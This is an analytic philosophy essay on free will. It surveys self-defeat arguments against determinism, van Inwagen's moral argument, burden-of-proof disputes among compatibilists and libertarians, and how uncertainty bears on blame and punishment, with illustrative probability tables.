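Lockie revived the argument in his book *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018), which he summarises in the post *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?* He thinks being justified, in the sense that matters here, means having thought as one ought. His example is a lazy detective who fails to seal a crime scene, contaminates the DNA evidence and barely reads the witness statements, then sincerely believes that a certain suspect did it. Lockie accepts that the belief may have been involuntary, but holds that the detective is still unjustified because he could and should have investigated properly. So Lockie requires only that people can reason differently, not that they can believe whatever they choose.

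Zanetti (2019), in *A Critique of the Indirect Epistemic Transcendental Argument for Freedom*, sets out the argument in steps like these:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise, and so nobody can reason otherwise.
2. A person can be unjustified only if she could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is ever unjustified.
4. If nobody is ever unjustified, nobody is ever justified either.
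5. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing anything, including determinism.

Compatibilists such as Lewis can reject the first step, so the argument mainly threatens hard determinists and those sceptics who agree that nobody can do otherwise. The second step relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the detective could not have sealed the scene, it would be unfair to say that he ought to have sealed it. Many sceptics about free will accept this principle.

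### "Ought" and "able not to"

The fourth step is the weak one, as Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu explain in *Free Will and Epistemology*, a 2019 special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy named after Lockie's book. The principle that "ought" implies "can" supports only the conclusion that if determinism is true, no one ever ought to have believed something else. Sapolsky could easily accept this about himself, because if he has excellent evidence for determinism, he isn't obliged to believe the opposite.

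To conclude that Sapolsky isn't justified in what he *does* believe, Lockie needs a second principle, that "ought" implies "able not to". On this principle, Sapolsky ought to believe what the evidence supports only if he is able not to believe it.

Elzein and Pernu give counterexamples. Most people can't doubt that 1 + 1 = 2, but they have very good reason to believe it. Nobody can hold a hand in a flame for five minutes, but people still ought not to. "Ought" plausibly implies "can" because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it isn't unreasonable to demand something people can't avoid doing, since everyone meets that demand without trying.

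Lockie might say instead that people have obligations only where they are responsible for meeting them, and that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise. Elzein and Pernu answer with the example of a five-year-old who works out that 5 × 5 = 25. She may be too young to be held responsible for getting the answer right, but she ought to believe it because the arithmetic supports it.

Lockie also argues that "justified" can be used only in contrast with "unjustified", just as someone who couldn't make sense of something not being red couldn't use the word "red". Elzein and Pernu reply that a determinist can make sense of unjustified beliefs, because she can imagine a world without determinism in which people have them, although she thinks our world happens to contain none.

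This last claim has the awkward implication that flat-earthers and lazy detectives all reason exactly as they ought. Chevarie-Cossette uses this implication to build a better argument, which doesn't need the second principle. He thinks only a world of saints could contain obligations that everybody always meets. So if nobody could ever do otherwise, and "ought" implies "can", there are no obligations at all. Then nobody is irrational, and so nobody is rational either.

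A determinist can answer this argument by denying that "ought" implies "can" for beliefs. Someone who can't stop believing contradictions is still irrational, though we might excuse him. Chevarie-Cossette resists this reply. Professional duties may not imply "can", since a dean who misses a meeting because of a car accident was still obliged to attend. But Chevarie-Cossette thinks true beliefs, like morality and unlike etiquette, matter in their own right, so he expects intellectual obligations to work like moral ones. He concludes that the sceptic must either accept that people may be able to do otherwise or give up "ought implies can" altogether.

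The man in the tinfoil hat seems a stronger example than this allows. Health matters in its own right, and a patient who can't recover is still ill. Similarly, a belief can fit the evidence badly even if the believer can do nothing about it. If so, a determinist can still call beliefs rational or irrational, and she loses only the right to say that irrational people ought to have done better. Epicurus's original complaint was that she can't say this, and it seems fair against a hard determinist who keeps "ought implies can".

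### Can a determinist do without "ought"?

Lockie argues that this retreat is impossible because anyone who urges us to drop the last "ought" from our thinking about belief is telling us that we ought to drop it.

Zanetti tests the charge by asking what we commit ourselves to when we make a judgement. Suppose a detective says that the butler did it but that there is no evidence he did. This is irrational, so judging that something is true commits us to there being evidence for it. Now suppose another detective says that the butler did it and that he carefully gathered good evidence, but that nobody has an *obligation* to be careful. This opinion may be strange, but it doesn't undermine his verdict. An archer can likewise aim at the centre of the target without thinking that she has a duty to. So the determinist can recommend her view as true and well supported without implying that anyone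 is obliged to accept it.

In his preface to the special issue, Lockie answers that evidence and reliability work well alongside "ought", but that nobody has shown they could replace it everywhere, including when we assess our own standards. He thinks philosophers who propose to replace the whole framework make it sound too easy. His demand for more work is reasonable, but it does not show that the determinist contradicts herself.

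### Unjustifiable and false

Even if Lockie's argument works, it wouldn't show that determinism is false. Chevarie-Cossette illustrates the difference between a false belief and an unjustified one with a student called Tommy. On Monday, Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, which is false because he believes it. On Tuesday, he believes that he won't form any justified beliefs all day. That could easily be true, but if it is, he isn't justified in believing it.

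Lockie's hard determinist is in the same position as Tommy on Tuesday, because nobody could be justified in believing her theory if it were true, though it might still be true. Lockie concludes only that we have to think and act on the assumption that we are free. Zanetti finds this unsatisfying, because a determinist doesn't merely doubt that we are free but offers evidence that we aren't. If the evidence were good, we would be unable to stop assuming something false. Panagiotou, in a thesis arguing that rationality requires the ability to do otherwise, sees the same weakness in Kantian arguments of this sort. Their conclusions are about how the mind must conceive of the world, and Panagiotou tries to turn them into conclusions about what rational agents are.

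If determinism is true, the fifth step applies to libertarians as much as to Sapolsky, so they aren't justified in believing that they have free will. To conclude that determinism is false, Lockie would have to add that some people are justified in his sense. Most of us would probably agree that some people have thought as they ought. But then we would be inferring a fact about the laws of nature from a fact about how people ought to think, which is very close to what van Inwagen does with blame.

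### Van Inwagen's moral argument

Van Inwagen's argument goes like this:

1. Some people are morally responsible for some of the things they have done.
2. Nobody would be morally responsible for anything if nobody had free will, meaning the ability to do otherwise.
3. If determinism is true, nobody has free will.
4. So determinism is false.

He supports the third premise with the Consequence Argument, and he thinks the second premise survives Frankfurt's cases, which concern only a single unavoidable act.

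Van Inwagen thinks the first premise is more certain than anything a philosopher could say against it. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), he recalls a philosopher who denied in print that anyone is morally responsible, but who called it a shoddy thing to do when somebody stole his books. The story shows that blame is hard to give up, but not that the thief deserved it, since people also find it hard to stop fearing harmless spiders.

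### Physics from morality

The obvious objection is that we can't find out about physics by thinking about blame. Chevarie-Cossette (2021), in *Knowing About Responsibility*, supposes that he is to blame for forgetting the milk on his way home. If that could refute the deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, physicists should be collecting cases of blameworthy people as evidence. On this view, someone who doesn't know whether determinism is true, and who thinks that it rules out responsibility, should suspend belief in responsibility until she finds out, which would leave her unsure whether anyone deserves punishment.

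Van Inwagen replies by comparing his argument to our reasoning about a Universal Deceiver, a being who makes all our experiences misleading. We have never investigated whether there is one, but we conclude that there isn't because we think our ordinary claims to knowledge are mostly correct. Nobody tells us to suspend belief in tables and chairs until someone has searched the universe. If this inference is acceptable, van Inwagen asks, why may we not infer from the fact that people are responsible that determinism is false? He calls the two problems "essentially the same" and accuses his critics of treating them "in arbitrarily different ways".

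Chevarie-Cossette reports two answers from E. J. Coffman. Perhaps we know without inference that there is no deceiver. Or perhaps we know it because a real world of tables and chairs explains our experience better than a deceiver does. Indeterminism has no such advantage, since we observe nothing that only indeterminism explains.

Chevarie-Cossette's preferred answer is that we should suspect a mistake when an argument moves from one subject to a very different one. If I started with premises about Algerian cooking and concluded that Algeria is the largest country in Africa, I would probably have confused "dessert" with "desert", even though the conclusion is true. The inference about the deceiver is suspicious too, but we have to put up with it, because otherwise we must either say that we don't know we have hands or adopt an implausible theory of knowledge. With determinism, we can avoid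 the suspicious inference more easily, by continuing to believe that people are responsible and admitting that we don't know whether determinism would rule out responsibility.

This seems a better response than suspending belief in responsibility. It doesn't prove that compatibilism is true, but it does mean that support for one of the moral argument's premises can weaken support for another. The more convincing the Consequence Argument is, the more someone who is unsure about determinism should worry that nobody is responsible.

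An example shows how much the argument can achieve. Suppose that, leaving aside her views on responsibility, a woman thinks determinism is 50 per cent likely and incompatibilism 70 per cent likely, and treats the two as independent. She then becomes certain that people are sometimes responsible. This rules out determinism and incompatibilism both being true, which she had considered 35 per cent likely. If responsibility is equally likely in all the remaining cases, the probability that determinism is false rises to 50/65, or about 77 per cent, and the probability of incompatibilism falls to 35/65, or about 54 per cent.

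Beliefs about morality can therefore affect what it is reasonable to believe about physics, and they must do so for anyone who gives incompatibilism a serious chance. But the argument also makes her less confident in one of its premises, and if she is not certain that people are responsible, she may reasonably become less confident of that too.

Van Inwagen wrote in 1983 that we should become compatibilists if scientists found compelling evidence for determinism. He would then give up the third premise and keep the first. So he holds his belief in responsibility more firmly than the other beliefs involved, and he believes determinism is false partly because nobody has produced good evidence for it.

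A libertarian can add that her conclusion contradicts no experiment, since physicists haven't settled whether determinism is true. But as Chevarie-Cossette points out, she needs indeterminism in the right mental events, such as decisions, and not just somewhere in the universe. So if the moral argument succeeds, it establishes something about the brain that neuroscientists haven't been able to.

### From indeterminism to agent causes

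Agent causation doesn't appear in either argument. If van Inwagen's premises are true, some choices are undetermined. Kane, Balaguer and Ginet would all accept that conclusion without adding agent causation, as does van Inwagen, who finds the idea baffling.

The moral argument supports agent causation only with two more premises. One is that people don't have enough control over choices that events cause but don't determine, and the other is that they don't have enough control over uncaused choices. Pereboom argues for both, but he doubts that agent causes exist, so he concludes that nobody deserves blame. Reid instead reasoned from responsibility to agent causation. He held that an act is justly credited to a person only if she, and not some other being, caused her will to take the course it did. For someone who accepts the extra premises, the belief that people deserve blame is therefore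 the main reason to believe in agent causes.

That belief then has to support a stronger conclusion than it does in van Inwagen's version. Van Inwagen needs only some indeterminism, which many physicists already accept. An agent-causalist needs people to have a special causal power, and if Pereboom is right about the statistical laws, she also needs either an incredible coincidence or a departure from physics that nobody has observed. Alice's friend may be very sure that she was to blame for lying to him. It is less clear that his certainty should outweigh all of Pereboom's objections to agent causes, since he could instead doubt the premise that only an agent cause can be to blame.

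Lockie describes the freedom he defends with the self-defeat argument as being the source of one's own actions, including mental ones, which might make the argument seem closer to agent causation. But he supports this mostly with separate evidence that the brain is capable of slow, conscious, controlled thinking, not just quick automatic reactions. A compatibilist can accept that people have that capacity.

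Chevarie-Cossette also considers a version of the argument about sources. If causes beyond our control mean that we aren't the source of our actions, they seem to mean that we aren't the source of our beliefs either, and then perhaps none of our beliefs is rational. He replies that the two cases need different kinds of source. Agatha Christie's Inspector Japp can't rationally conclude that the killer is a woman from an earring he doesn't know is in the room, because the evidence has to be his. But once he has seen the earring, he needn't be ultimately responsible for having looked. Galen Strawson's regress arises because responsibility for an action seems to require responsibility for what led to it, whereas justification can stop at something Japp simply sees, or rest on how well his beliefs fit together.

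An agent-causalist could still argue that undetermined reasoning needs an agent to control it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Japp will see the earring, understand what it means and draw the wrong conclusion anyway. That makes him a worse detective, and if only chance settles which conclusion he reaches, it is hard to see how he controls his thinking. Perhaps Japp himself settles it, as an agent cause. But a detective whose grasp of the evidence always led him to the right conclusion would reason at least as well, and he wouldn't need to be an agent cause.

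## Who carries the burden of proof

A libertarian can say that Inspector Japp may be an agent cause, and a critic can answer that nobody has shown that he is one. Each side often then claims that the other has the burden of proof. If the critic has it, libertarians may go on believing in agent causes until he gives an argument against their existence. If the libertarian has it, the critic may go on disbelieving. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding who has the burden, and these favour different sides.

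### Having evidence and offering it

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) distinguish two obligations that the phrase "burden of proof" covers. One is to have enough evidence for what you believe or do. The other is to offer evidence to other people at some point in a discussion. A man with a toothache has excellent evidence that he is in pain, but he doesn't have to argue for it unless someone doubts him.

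Aijaz and colleagues think one side has a heavier obligation to possess evidence only when something other than the truth is at stake. Suppose a man wonders whether to climb a borrowed ladder to clean his gutters. If he climbs it and it is unsafe, he may die, but if he wrongly refuses to climb it, he only has dirty gutters. So he needs good evidence that the ladder is safe before he climbs, but no evidence that it is unsafe before he stays on the ground. If he were merely curious about the ladder, evidence either way would count equally, because anything that makes it more likely to be safe makes it less likely to be unsafe by the same amount.

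### Whoever calls something impossible

William Lycan's *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003) attacks the widely held beliefs that free will and determinism look incompatible at first sight, and that compatibilists must therefore explain how the two can coexist, ideally by analysing free action in a way that plainly fits determinism. Lycan holds that anyone who thinks something is impossible, when it isn't obviously impossible, owes us an argument. This makes compatibilism the default on any topic. Todd and Rabern's *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism* illustrates the idea with water. If someone asked for a reason to think that water on Earth is compatible with water on Mars, we would ask why it shouldn't be.

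Laura Ekstrom takes the opposite view, that the compatibilist needs a positive argument. In the extract on Under the Name of Reason, Nahmias and his co-authors find it unclear why the compatibilist would need one unless most people find incompatibilism intuitive. Determinism is a thesis about laws and states of the universe, and nothing in its definition has an obvious logical bearing on freedom.

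Someone may still sense a conflict between free will and determinism before she can say what it is. A blog post called *Prima-facie incompatibilities* (2006) reports that Lycan told a class that, at first sight, anything is compatible with anything. The post replies that people can often guess that there is an argument for a claim before they find it, and that these guesses are right more often than chance would explain. Such impressions can be wrong. It seemed obvious that every description picks out a set of things until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. But Lycan recommends starting with whatever seems plausible, so a person to whom free will and determinism seem incompatible has some reason to think they are.

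Lycan's rule is much more reasonable if it only settles who should argue first. A rule that allowed people to believe in compatibilism without any evidence would be, as Aijaz and colleagues put it, very controversial. On the weaker reading, compatibilists may wait for an argument against their view, but they have had one since Carl Ginet published an early form of the Consequence Argument in 1966, so the question now is how good that argument is.

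The rule also protects people Lycan didn't set out to help, because a critic who calls agent causation incoherent is claiming that something is impossible and must argue for it. The same goes for Hobart, who thought that nobody could act freely without determinism, and Galen Strawson, who thinks that nobody could have free will at all. But the rule does little to help agent-causalists, who need to show more than that their view is coherent.

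### Every determined world

Kadri Vihvelin thinks that incompatibilists have more to prove because of the form of their claim. Her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a "free will world" as a possible world in which at least one human-like creature acts freely at least once. On her definitions, compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that there are such worlds, but compatibilists hold that some of them are deterministic and incompatibilists hold that none are. If there are no free will worlds, both are wrong and "impossibilism" is true.

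Compatibilists and incompatibilists must both show that free will is possible, but incompatibilists must also show that no one has it in any deterministic world. Vihvelin concludes that once someone has shown that free will is possible, compatibilists need only show that the arguments for incompatibilism fail.

McKenna resists this conclusion, with good reason. Even if a person in an undetermined world could act freely, and every argument for incompatibilism so far has a flaw, it doesn't follow that anyone in a deterministic world acts freely. Similarly, finding a mistake in a proof that God doesn't exist doesn't show that God exists. McKenna and other compatibilists, including Frankfurt and Fischer, have offered positive accounts of what freedom or responsibility consists in.

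Incompatibilists don't have to examine deterministic worlds one by one to argue that none of them contains free will. The Consequence Argument relies on no particular fact about our world except that it had a past before there were people. If the argument works here, it works for every deterministic world with such a past.

Vihvelin's definitions cause a further problem. McKenna points out how close Pereboom comes to impossibilism. Pereboom thinks free will requires agent causation, so if someone convinced him that agent causation was incoherent, he would become an impossibilist. He would then no longer be an incompatibilist on Vihvelin's definitions, although his argument that determinism rules out responsibility would be the same. Mickelson, in *A critique of Vihvelin's Three-fold Classification*, agrees with Vihvelin that the standard definition misses the idea that deterministic laws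 are a *threat* to free will, but rejects her replacement.

### Who must support the transfer principle?

McKenna has also argued with van Inwagen's defenders over who must support a premise. Van Inwagen has a second argument for incompatibilism, the Direct Argument, which concerns responsibility and doesn't mention the ability to do otherwise, so Frankfurt's examples don't affect it. Let "NRp" mean that p is true and that nobody is, or ever has been, even partly responsible for the fact that p. The Direct Argument has essentially the same steps as the Consequence Argument, with NR in place of N. Its counterpart to Beta is the transfer principle: from NRp and NR(if p then q), infer NRq.

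Schnall and Widerker, in *The Direct Argument and the burden of proof*, explain how van Inwagen supports this rule. Suppose a cobra bites John on his thirtieth birthday. If nobody is responsible for the bite, or for the fact that he dies that day if it bites him, then nobody is responsible for his dying that day. Van Inwagen thinks examples like this put the burden on the critic, who must either find a counterexample that people can judge without first settling whether determinism is compatible with responsibility, or find more plausible propositions that entail that it is.

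McKenna objects that in van Inwagen's examples, the chain of events never passes through a normal person making up his mind. He imagines a deterministic world in which George Bush has promised his daughter that he will dance with abandon. Bush worries that he will be a laughing stock on television, thinks it over, and dances. The chain runs from the remote past to Bush's existence, then to his deliberation, then to the dance. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about the last step, and van Inwagen's example about a snake is no evidence about that step. So McKenna thinks van Inwagen still has the burden of proof.

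Schnall and Widerker offer the kind of example McKenna wants. Jones, a soldier, phones in sick. Later his commanding officer sees a man who looks exactly like Jones frolicking on a beach, and after some thought decides to reprimand Jones severely. The officer isn't to blame for believing that he saw Jones, or for the fact that if he believes this, he reprimands Jones. So he isn't to blame for the reprimand. We would be puzzled if someone blamed him for the reprimand but for neither of the other two things.

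A compatibilist can agree that the officer is blameless without accepting the general rule. The officer has an ordinary excuse, since he made an honest mistake and responded sensibly to it, but Alice has no such excuse for lying. A fair test of the rule would need a case where both premises hold and a normal person does something wrong without any ordinary excuse. But the two sides disagree about determined wrongdoers, so neither is likely to find a test that the other accepts.

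Schnall and Widerker also argue that van Inwagen doesn't need such a test. They compare him with Peter Singer, who argued that we must save a child drowning in a shallow pond even if we ruin our clothes, because we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without a comparable sacrifice. Singer then applied the principle to famine relief. Opponents who accept the principle for the pond but not for famine must explain why distance or numbers make a difference. Similarly, a compatibilist who accepts the transfer principle except when it threatens compatibilism makes an ad hoc exception.

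This is right, but a compatibilist can explain why Alice differs from the snake. The snake's venom works the same way whatever reasons there are, whereas Alice's lie depends on how she weighs reasons. If responsibility comes from responding to reasons, Alice can be responsible for a lie that results from facts she isn't responsible for, because her deliberation is part of the process that produces it. An incompatibilist will reject this account, but it gives a reason for not applying the rule to her.

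Critics have also tried to find counterexamples to the rule. In Mark Ravizza's example, Betty sets off an explosion that starts an avalanche, which crushes an enemy camp. She does not know that a melting glacier is about to start another avalanche that would have crushed the camp at the same time. Nobody is responsible for the melting, or for the fact that the camp is crushed if the ice melts, but Betty is responsible for the crushed camp. An incompatibilist can restrict the rule to cases with only one path to the outcome. The deterministic history of Alice's lie has only one path, so the restricted rule still applies to her, and the dispute about deliberation remains.

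### Common sense until someone refutes it

Reid thought that we have reason to believe common sense before anyone argues for it, and that those who reject it must argue against it. G. E. Moore used the same idea against sceptics in the twentieth century, saying that he was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in an argument that nobody can know such things. Lycan (2019), in *On Evidence in Philosophy*, applies a version of Moore's method to free will. He treats common-sense beliefs as fallible evidence, so a combination of good reasons could still refute them.

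This rule favours everyone who thinks that people are free, but it isn't obvious that it favours compatibilists over libertarians. David Lewis had an argument that it does, which Todd and Rabern set out in steps like these:

1. People know that they sometimes act freely.
2. Nobody knows whether everything is predetermined.
3. So, as far as anyone can tell, people may be free and predetermined at once.
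4. If that is so, it is possible to be both free and predetermined.
5. So compatibilism is true.

The fourth step needs care, because things that are possible for all we know can turn out to be impossible. Before people understood chemistry, water might have contained no hydrogen, for all they knew. But if water *is* H₂O, there couldn't be water without hydrogen. Lewis thought free will is different, because if it is incompatible with determinism, philosophers should be able to find this out by reasoning, whereas chemists had to discover what water is.

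Todd and Rabern answer with a comparison to dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. A dualist should admit that an all-knowing oracle might tell her that everything is physical. She would then conclude that consciousness is physical, not that she isn't conscious. Her readiness to change her mind doesn't oblige her to think now that a purely physical world could contain consciousness. Similarly, van Inwagen would become a compatibilist if scientists proved determinism. John Martin Fischer calls this flip-flopping and thinks it is unstable, while Todd and Rabern think it is a principled way to resist Lewis's argument. Andrew Bailey and Amy Seymour also defended flip-flopping in 2021.

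Bergmann (2022), in *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism*, shares Lycan's respect for common sense but argues that Lycan's defence of compatibilism fails, and that someone who relies on common sense can plausibly put the burden of proof on compatibilists. If it seems obvious to such a person both that people are free and that they wouldn't be if everything were settled before their birth, she has the same kind of reason to believe both. Lycan defends his compatibilism in *Replies to Bergmann and Conee* (2022).

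Bergmann's suggestion works only if incompatibilism is part of common sense. Surveys give mixed results on this, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers have used them to shift the burden of proof. *Is Common Sense neither Compatibilist nor Incompatibilist* (Becklloyd 2021) attributes to Vihvelin the rare position that common sense includes no view about whether free will and determinism are compatible. That seems plausible, since few people think about determinism until they encounter it in philosophy.

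Common sense helps the agent-causalist even less. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Vihvelin's *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* describes our common-sense beliefs about free will in order to show that they don't commit us to agent causation.

### Moore's hands and Steward's agents

Steward (2020), in *Free Will and External Reality*, uses Moore's method to defend libertarianism. She argues that if determinism were true, there would be no agents, but there are agents, so determinism is false. She thinks we can be more certain that there are agents than of any principle that would cast doubt on their existence. Even a scientist's evidence for determinism would depend on scientists having done experiments.

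Critics of Steward often object that determinism is a matter for physicists, so no armchair argument can refute it. Steward replies that this is a dogma. She accepts that physicists might one day discover something that entails determinism, and that we should then reconsider, but she says it doesn't follow that nobody can have a reason to reject it now. She thinks the main question is whether the laws of nature dictate everything that happens or only constrain it, and that the existence of agents is a reason to think they only constrain it.

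Steward compares her argument with Moore's proof, in which he argues that he has two hands, so there is an external world. Many philosophers think Moore's proof is circular, because he can trust his eyes about his hands only if he is already justified in believing that there is an external world. Steward's argument doesn't have this fault, because we can notice that people eat apples and run marathons without first assuming that determinism is false.

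But a compatibilist is just as certain about the apples and the marathons. He denies that these actions would be impossible in a deterministic world, and Moore's method gives Steward no advantage on that point. She accepts that her argument won't persuade compatibilists who have independent reasons for their view. She hopes to persuade those who hold it mainly because they don't want our belief in agency to depend on future physics.

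### When is "begging the question" a fair charge?

Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one premise, so an opponent's rejection of a premise doesn't show that the argument begs the question. An argument begs the question when the person offering it has no independent reason for the premise. Steward distinguishes this fault from being unpersuasive, which depends on the audience. An argument can give one person a good reason to believe something and leave another unmoved.

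The Consequence Argument passes this test, even though it doesn't persuade Lewis. Lycan rejects incompatibilism, but he says in a note to *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* that he won't join the compatibilists who bring this charge.

The charge of begging the question is fair when a definition supplies the conclusion. Murray says O'Connor's account of decisions does this, and a critic of libertarianism does it by simply equating "undetermined" with "random".

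### Whoever adds a kind of cause

Most people believe that sparks, droughts and desires cause things. Agent-causalists add another kind of cause, and many philosophers think that agent-causalists must therefore justify the addition. Nahmias and his co-authors make a version of this argument by comparing definitions of free will. They imagine two philosophers, Hal and Dave, who agree that beliefs and desires cause actions. Dave adds that there are no actions unless these beliefs and desires are non-physical. He doesn't claim that they are non-physical, but his view requires more to be true before anyone can act, so he needs a reason that Hal doesn't.

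Incompatibilists resemble Dave, because they claim that free will requires indeterminism, and sometimes agent causation. This applies to sceptics as much as to libertarians. Pereboom doesn't have to show that agent causes exist, but he does have to show that free will requires them. Nahmias and his co-authors add that if the ordinary idea of free will turned out to require indeterminism, compatibilists could still recommend a less demanding one. Incompatibilists couldn't do the reverse, since there seems to be no point in making the idea harder to satisfy. An incompatibilist might reply that there is a point if we use the idea to justify punishment, because punishment may need a stronger justification than ordinary people realise.

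Chisholm thought that the burden of proof falls on critics of agent causation. We all hold beliefs such as that Jones killed his uncle. If you can restate this belief as a claim about events causing events, he wrote, you may have earned the right to joke about agents as causes. If you can't, then "the joke is entirely on you".

The translation is harder than it looks. Suppose Jones plans to kill his uncle for the inheritance. The plan makes him so agitated that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Jones's desire and belief caused the death, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. Event theorists say the desire must cause the death "in the right way", but they have had trouble saying what that way is.

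The lack of an analysis is a real problem, but it doesn't establish agent causation. Nobody can translate "there is a chair in the kitchen" into a statement about particles either, and we don't conclude that chairs are something over and above particles. Lycan disputes Chisholm's demand for an analysis, among other assumptions. Agent-causalists have not explained what "in the right way" adds either. They say that Jones causes the death for a purpose in one case and not in the other, which is true but doesn't explain what makes the cases different.

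If all causes are ultimately substances, the agent-causalist isn't adding a new kind of cause, but she still has to explain why causing things makes people, but not electrons, responsible.

### Blame, punishment and reasonable doubt

The ladder example suggests a different rule, based on the harm a mistake would do. Richard Double accused many libertarians of being hard-hearted because they think that people deserve blame only if they make libertarian free choices, admit that we lack good evidence that anyone makes them, and blame people anyway. Lemos (2017) recounts in *Hard-heartedness and Libertarianism Again* that Double made the charge in 2002 and that the two have argued over it since. Lemos lists Pereboom, Tamler Sommers, Manuel Vargas and Bruce Waller as having developed or endorsed the charge.

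A jury may convict a defendant only if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt that he committed the crime. Benjamin Vilhauer argued in 2009 that if there is reasonable doubt about whether the defendant acted freely, it is also unjust to do him serious harm on the ground that he deserves it. The legal scholar Adam Kolber extends the standard to the whole case for retribution. According to *Humility, Not Doubt*, a reply to him, Kolber thinks that retributivists must be very confident that people generally have free will and that punishment by the state is an appropriate response to wrongdoing, among other things. If a theory of punishment needs three independent claims and we are 95 per cent sure of each, we are only about 86 per cent sure of all three.

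In an abstract on PhilArchive, Michael Corrado describes sceptics who demand at least "clear and convincing evidence" that each person we punish acted freely. Compatibilists must also meet this demand if they think criminals deserve to suffer. A judge who is 80 per cent sure that compatibilism is true, and who thinks nobody is free if it is false, can be at most 80 per cent sure that a defendant acted freely. That is well short of the certainty she would require about fingerprints.

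Gregg Caruso, who published *How to Live Well Without Free Will* in 2026, thinks that nobody has the kind of control that could make punishment deserved, whether or not determinism is true. Carroll (2026), who interviews him in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, thinks Caruso wants to reject belief in such control because of its consequences, especially the idea that people deserve to be punished. Caruso still accepts law enforcement. He compares detaining dangerous offenders to quarantining people with a serious infection, whom we may isolate for everyone's safety although they have done nothing to deserve it.

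Double's accusation doesn't apply to libertarians who, like van Inwagen, think the evidence for free will is good. Lemos gives a roughly Kantian reply. Kant thought that treating a wrongdoer only as a means to other people's safety fails to respect him as a person. A libertarian can say that quarantine treats him as a hazard, while blame treats him as someone who can answer for what he did. This reply has some force, but making someone suffer for an act he probably couldn't help would be an odd way to respect him.

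Caruso's own proposal also carries a burden of proof. Detention harms the people detained, whatever we call the place that holds them. If we detain people because they are dangerous and not because they deserve it, we need good evidence that they are dangerous, and predictions of violence are often wrong. We also need a reason not to detain a dangerous person who has committed no crime. Defenders of desert can easily answer that such a person doesn't deserve to be detained.

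The greater the harm, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Alice's friend may reproach her and feel hurt for a day on much weaker evidence than a court would need to imprison her. The rule concerns only what we may do to people. A woman who thinks agent causation is 60 per cent likely can believe in it and still refuse to vote for retributive punishment, just as the man with the gutters can think the ladder is probably safe and stay on the ground.

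### What each position asserts and owes

Everyone who takes a position in this debate has some burden of proof. Hard determinists need evidence for determinism that current physics doesn't supply. Balaguer went further in a 2009 paper, *Why There Are No Good Arguments for Any Interesting Version of Determinism* (listed in Cal State LA's *Free Will papers*). *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) argues that compatibilists, who are sometimes thought to have no burden, have to give up the idea that the past and the laws are both fixed, and that attempts to avoid this, including Markosian's and List's, fail.

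| Position | Asserts | Owes |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism of any kind | Free will and determinism are incompatible, and people have free will | An argument for incompatibilism; a reason to think that choices are undetermined in the right place; an answer to the luck objection |
| Agent-causal libertarianism | All of the above, and that free choices have the person as their cause | In addition, a reason to think that events can't give enough control, and that people have this power in spite of what we know about physics |
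| Hard determinism | Incompatibilism, and that determinism is true | An argument for incompatibilism; evidence for determinism, or for near determinism in the brain |
| Hard incompatibilism | Determinism and mere chance both rule out free will, and people probably aren't agent causes | An argument for incompatibilism; an argument that events can't give enough control; evidence against agent causes |
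| Compatibilism | There could be free will in a deterministic world | An account of ability on which either the past or the laws need not be fixed, or of responsibility that doesn't require such an ability; a reason to treat manipulated people differently, or to blame them |

A compatibilist who also thinks that people deserve punishment owes a further argument that the control she describes is enough for that.

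### Putting numbers on the commitments

A view that asserts more can't be more probable than a view that asserts only part of it. The figures here are made up to illustrate the point and are not estimates. Suppose someone thinks that compatibilism is 30 per cent likely, so that incompatibilism is 70 per cent likely. If incompatibilism is true, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that determinism is false. If that is true as well, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that free will requires agent causation. Finally, she thinks it is 10 per cent likely that people are agent causes. The probability of agent-causal libertarianism falls with each step:

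- incompatibilism: 70 per cent;
- and determinism is false: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent;
- and only agent causes would be free: 0.49 × 0.8 = 39 per cent;
- and people are agent causes: 0.39 × 0.1 = about 4 per cent.

For simplicity, suppose that some other kind of libertarianism is true if incompatibilism is true, determinism is false, and free will doesn't require agent causation. Suppose also that hard incompatibilism counts only where determinism is false, although Pereboom's view also covers the case where it is true. A second person might agree with every figure except the last, which she puts at 90 per cent, perhaps because she is much surer that people deserve blame.

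| View | Agent causes 10 per cent likely | Agent causes 90 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|
| Hard incompatibilism | 35 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Compatibilism | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Hard determinism | 21 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Other libertarian views | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Agent-causal libertarianism | 4 per cent | 35 per cent |

Agent-causal libertarianism moves from last place to first because of one number. Counting commitments wouldn't have predicted this, because neither agent-causal libertarians nor hard incompatibilists have fewer. They share three of the four commitments and disagree only about the fourth. Choosing between them depends on how good the evidence about agent causes is, which a rule about the burden of proof can't settle.

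The table also shows that the seriousness of a mistake can matter more than the ranking. Suppose that people have free will if compatibilism is true. Then the second person thinks it 75 per cent likely that people have free will on one account or another, and the first thinks it 44 per cent likely. The second person may reasonably believe in free will, but if punishing people because they deserve it requires anything like 95 per cent confidence that they have free will, neither person may do so.

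### Does "burden" add anything?

Once a person has decided how likely each view is and how bad each mistake would be, she knows what to believe and what to do, so a rule about the burden of proof seems to add nothing. If she thinks compatibilism is only 30 per cent likely, she has no reason to believe it just because it is the "default". If she counted simplicity, or how things seem to most people, in reaching that figure, she shouldn't count them again.

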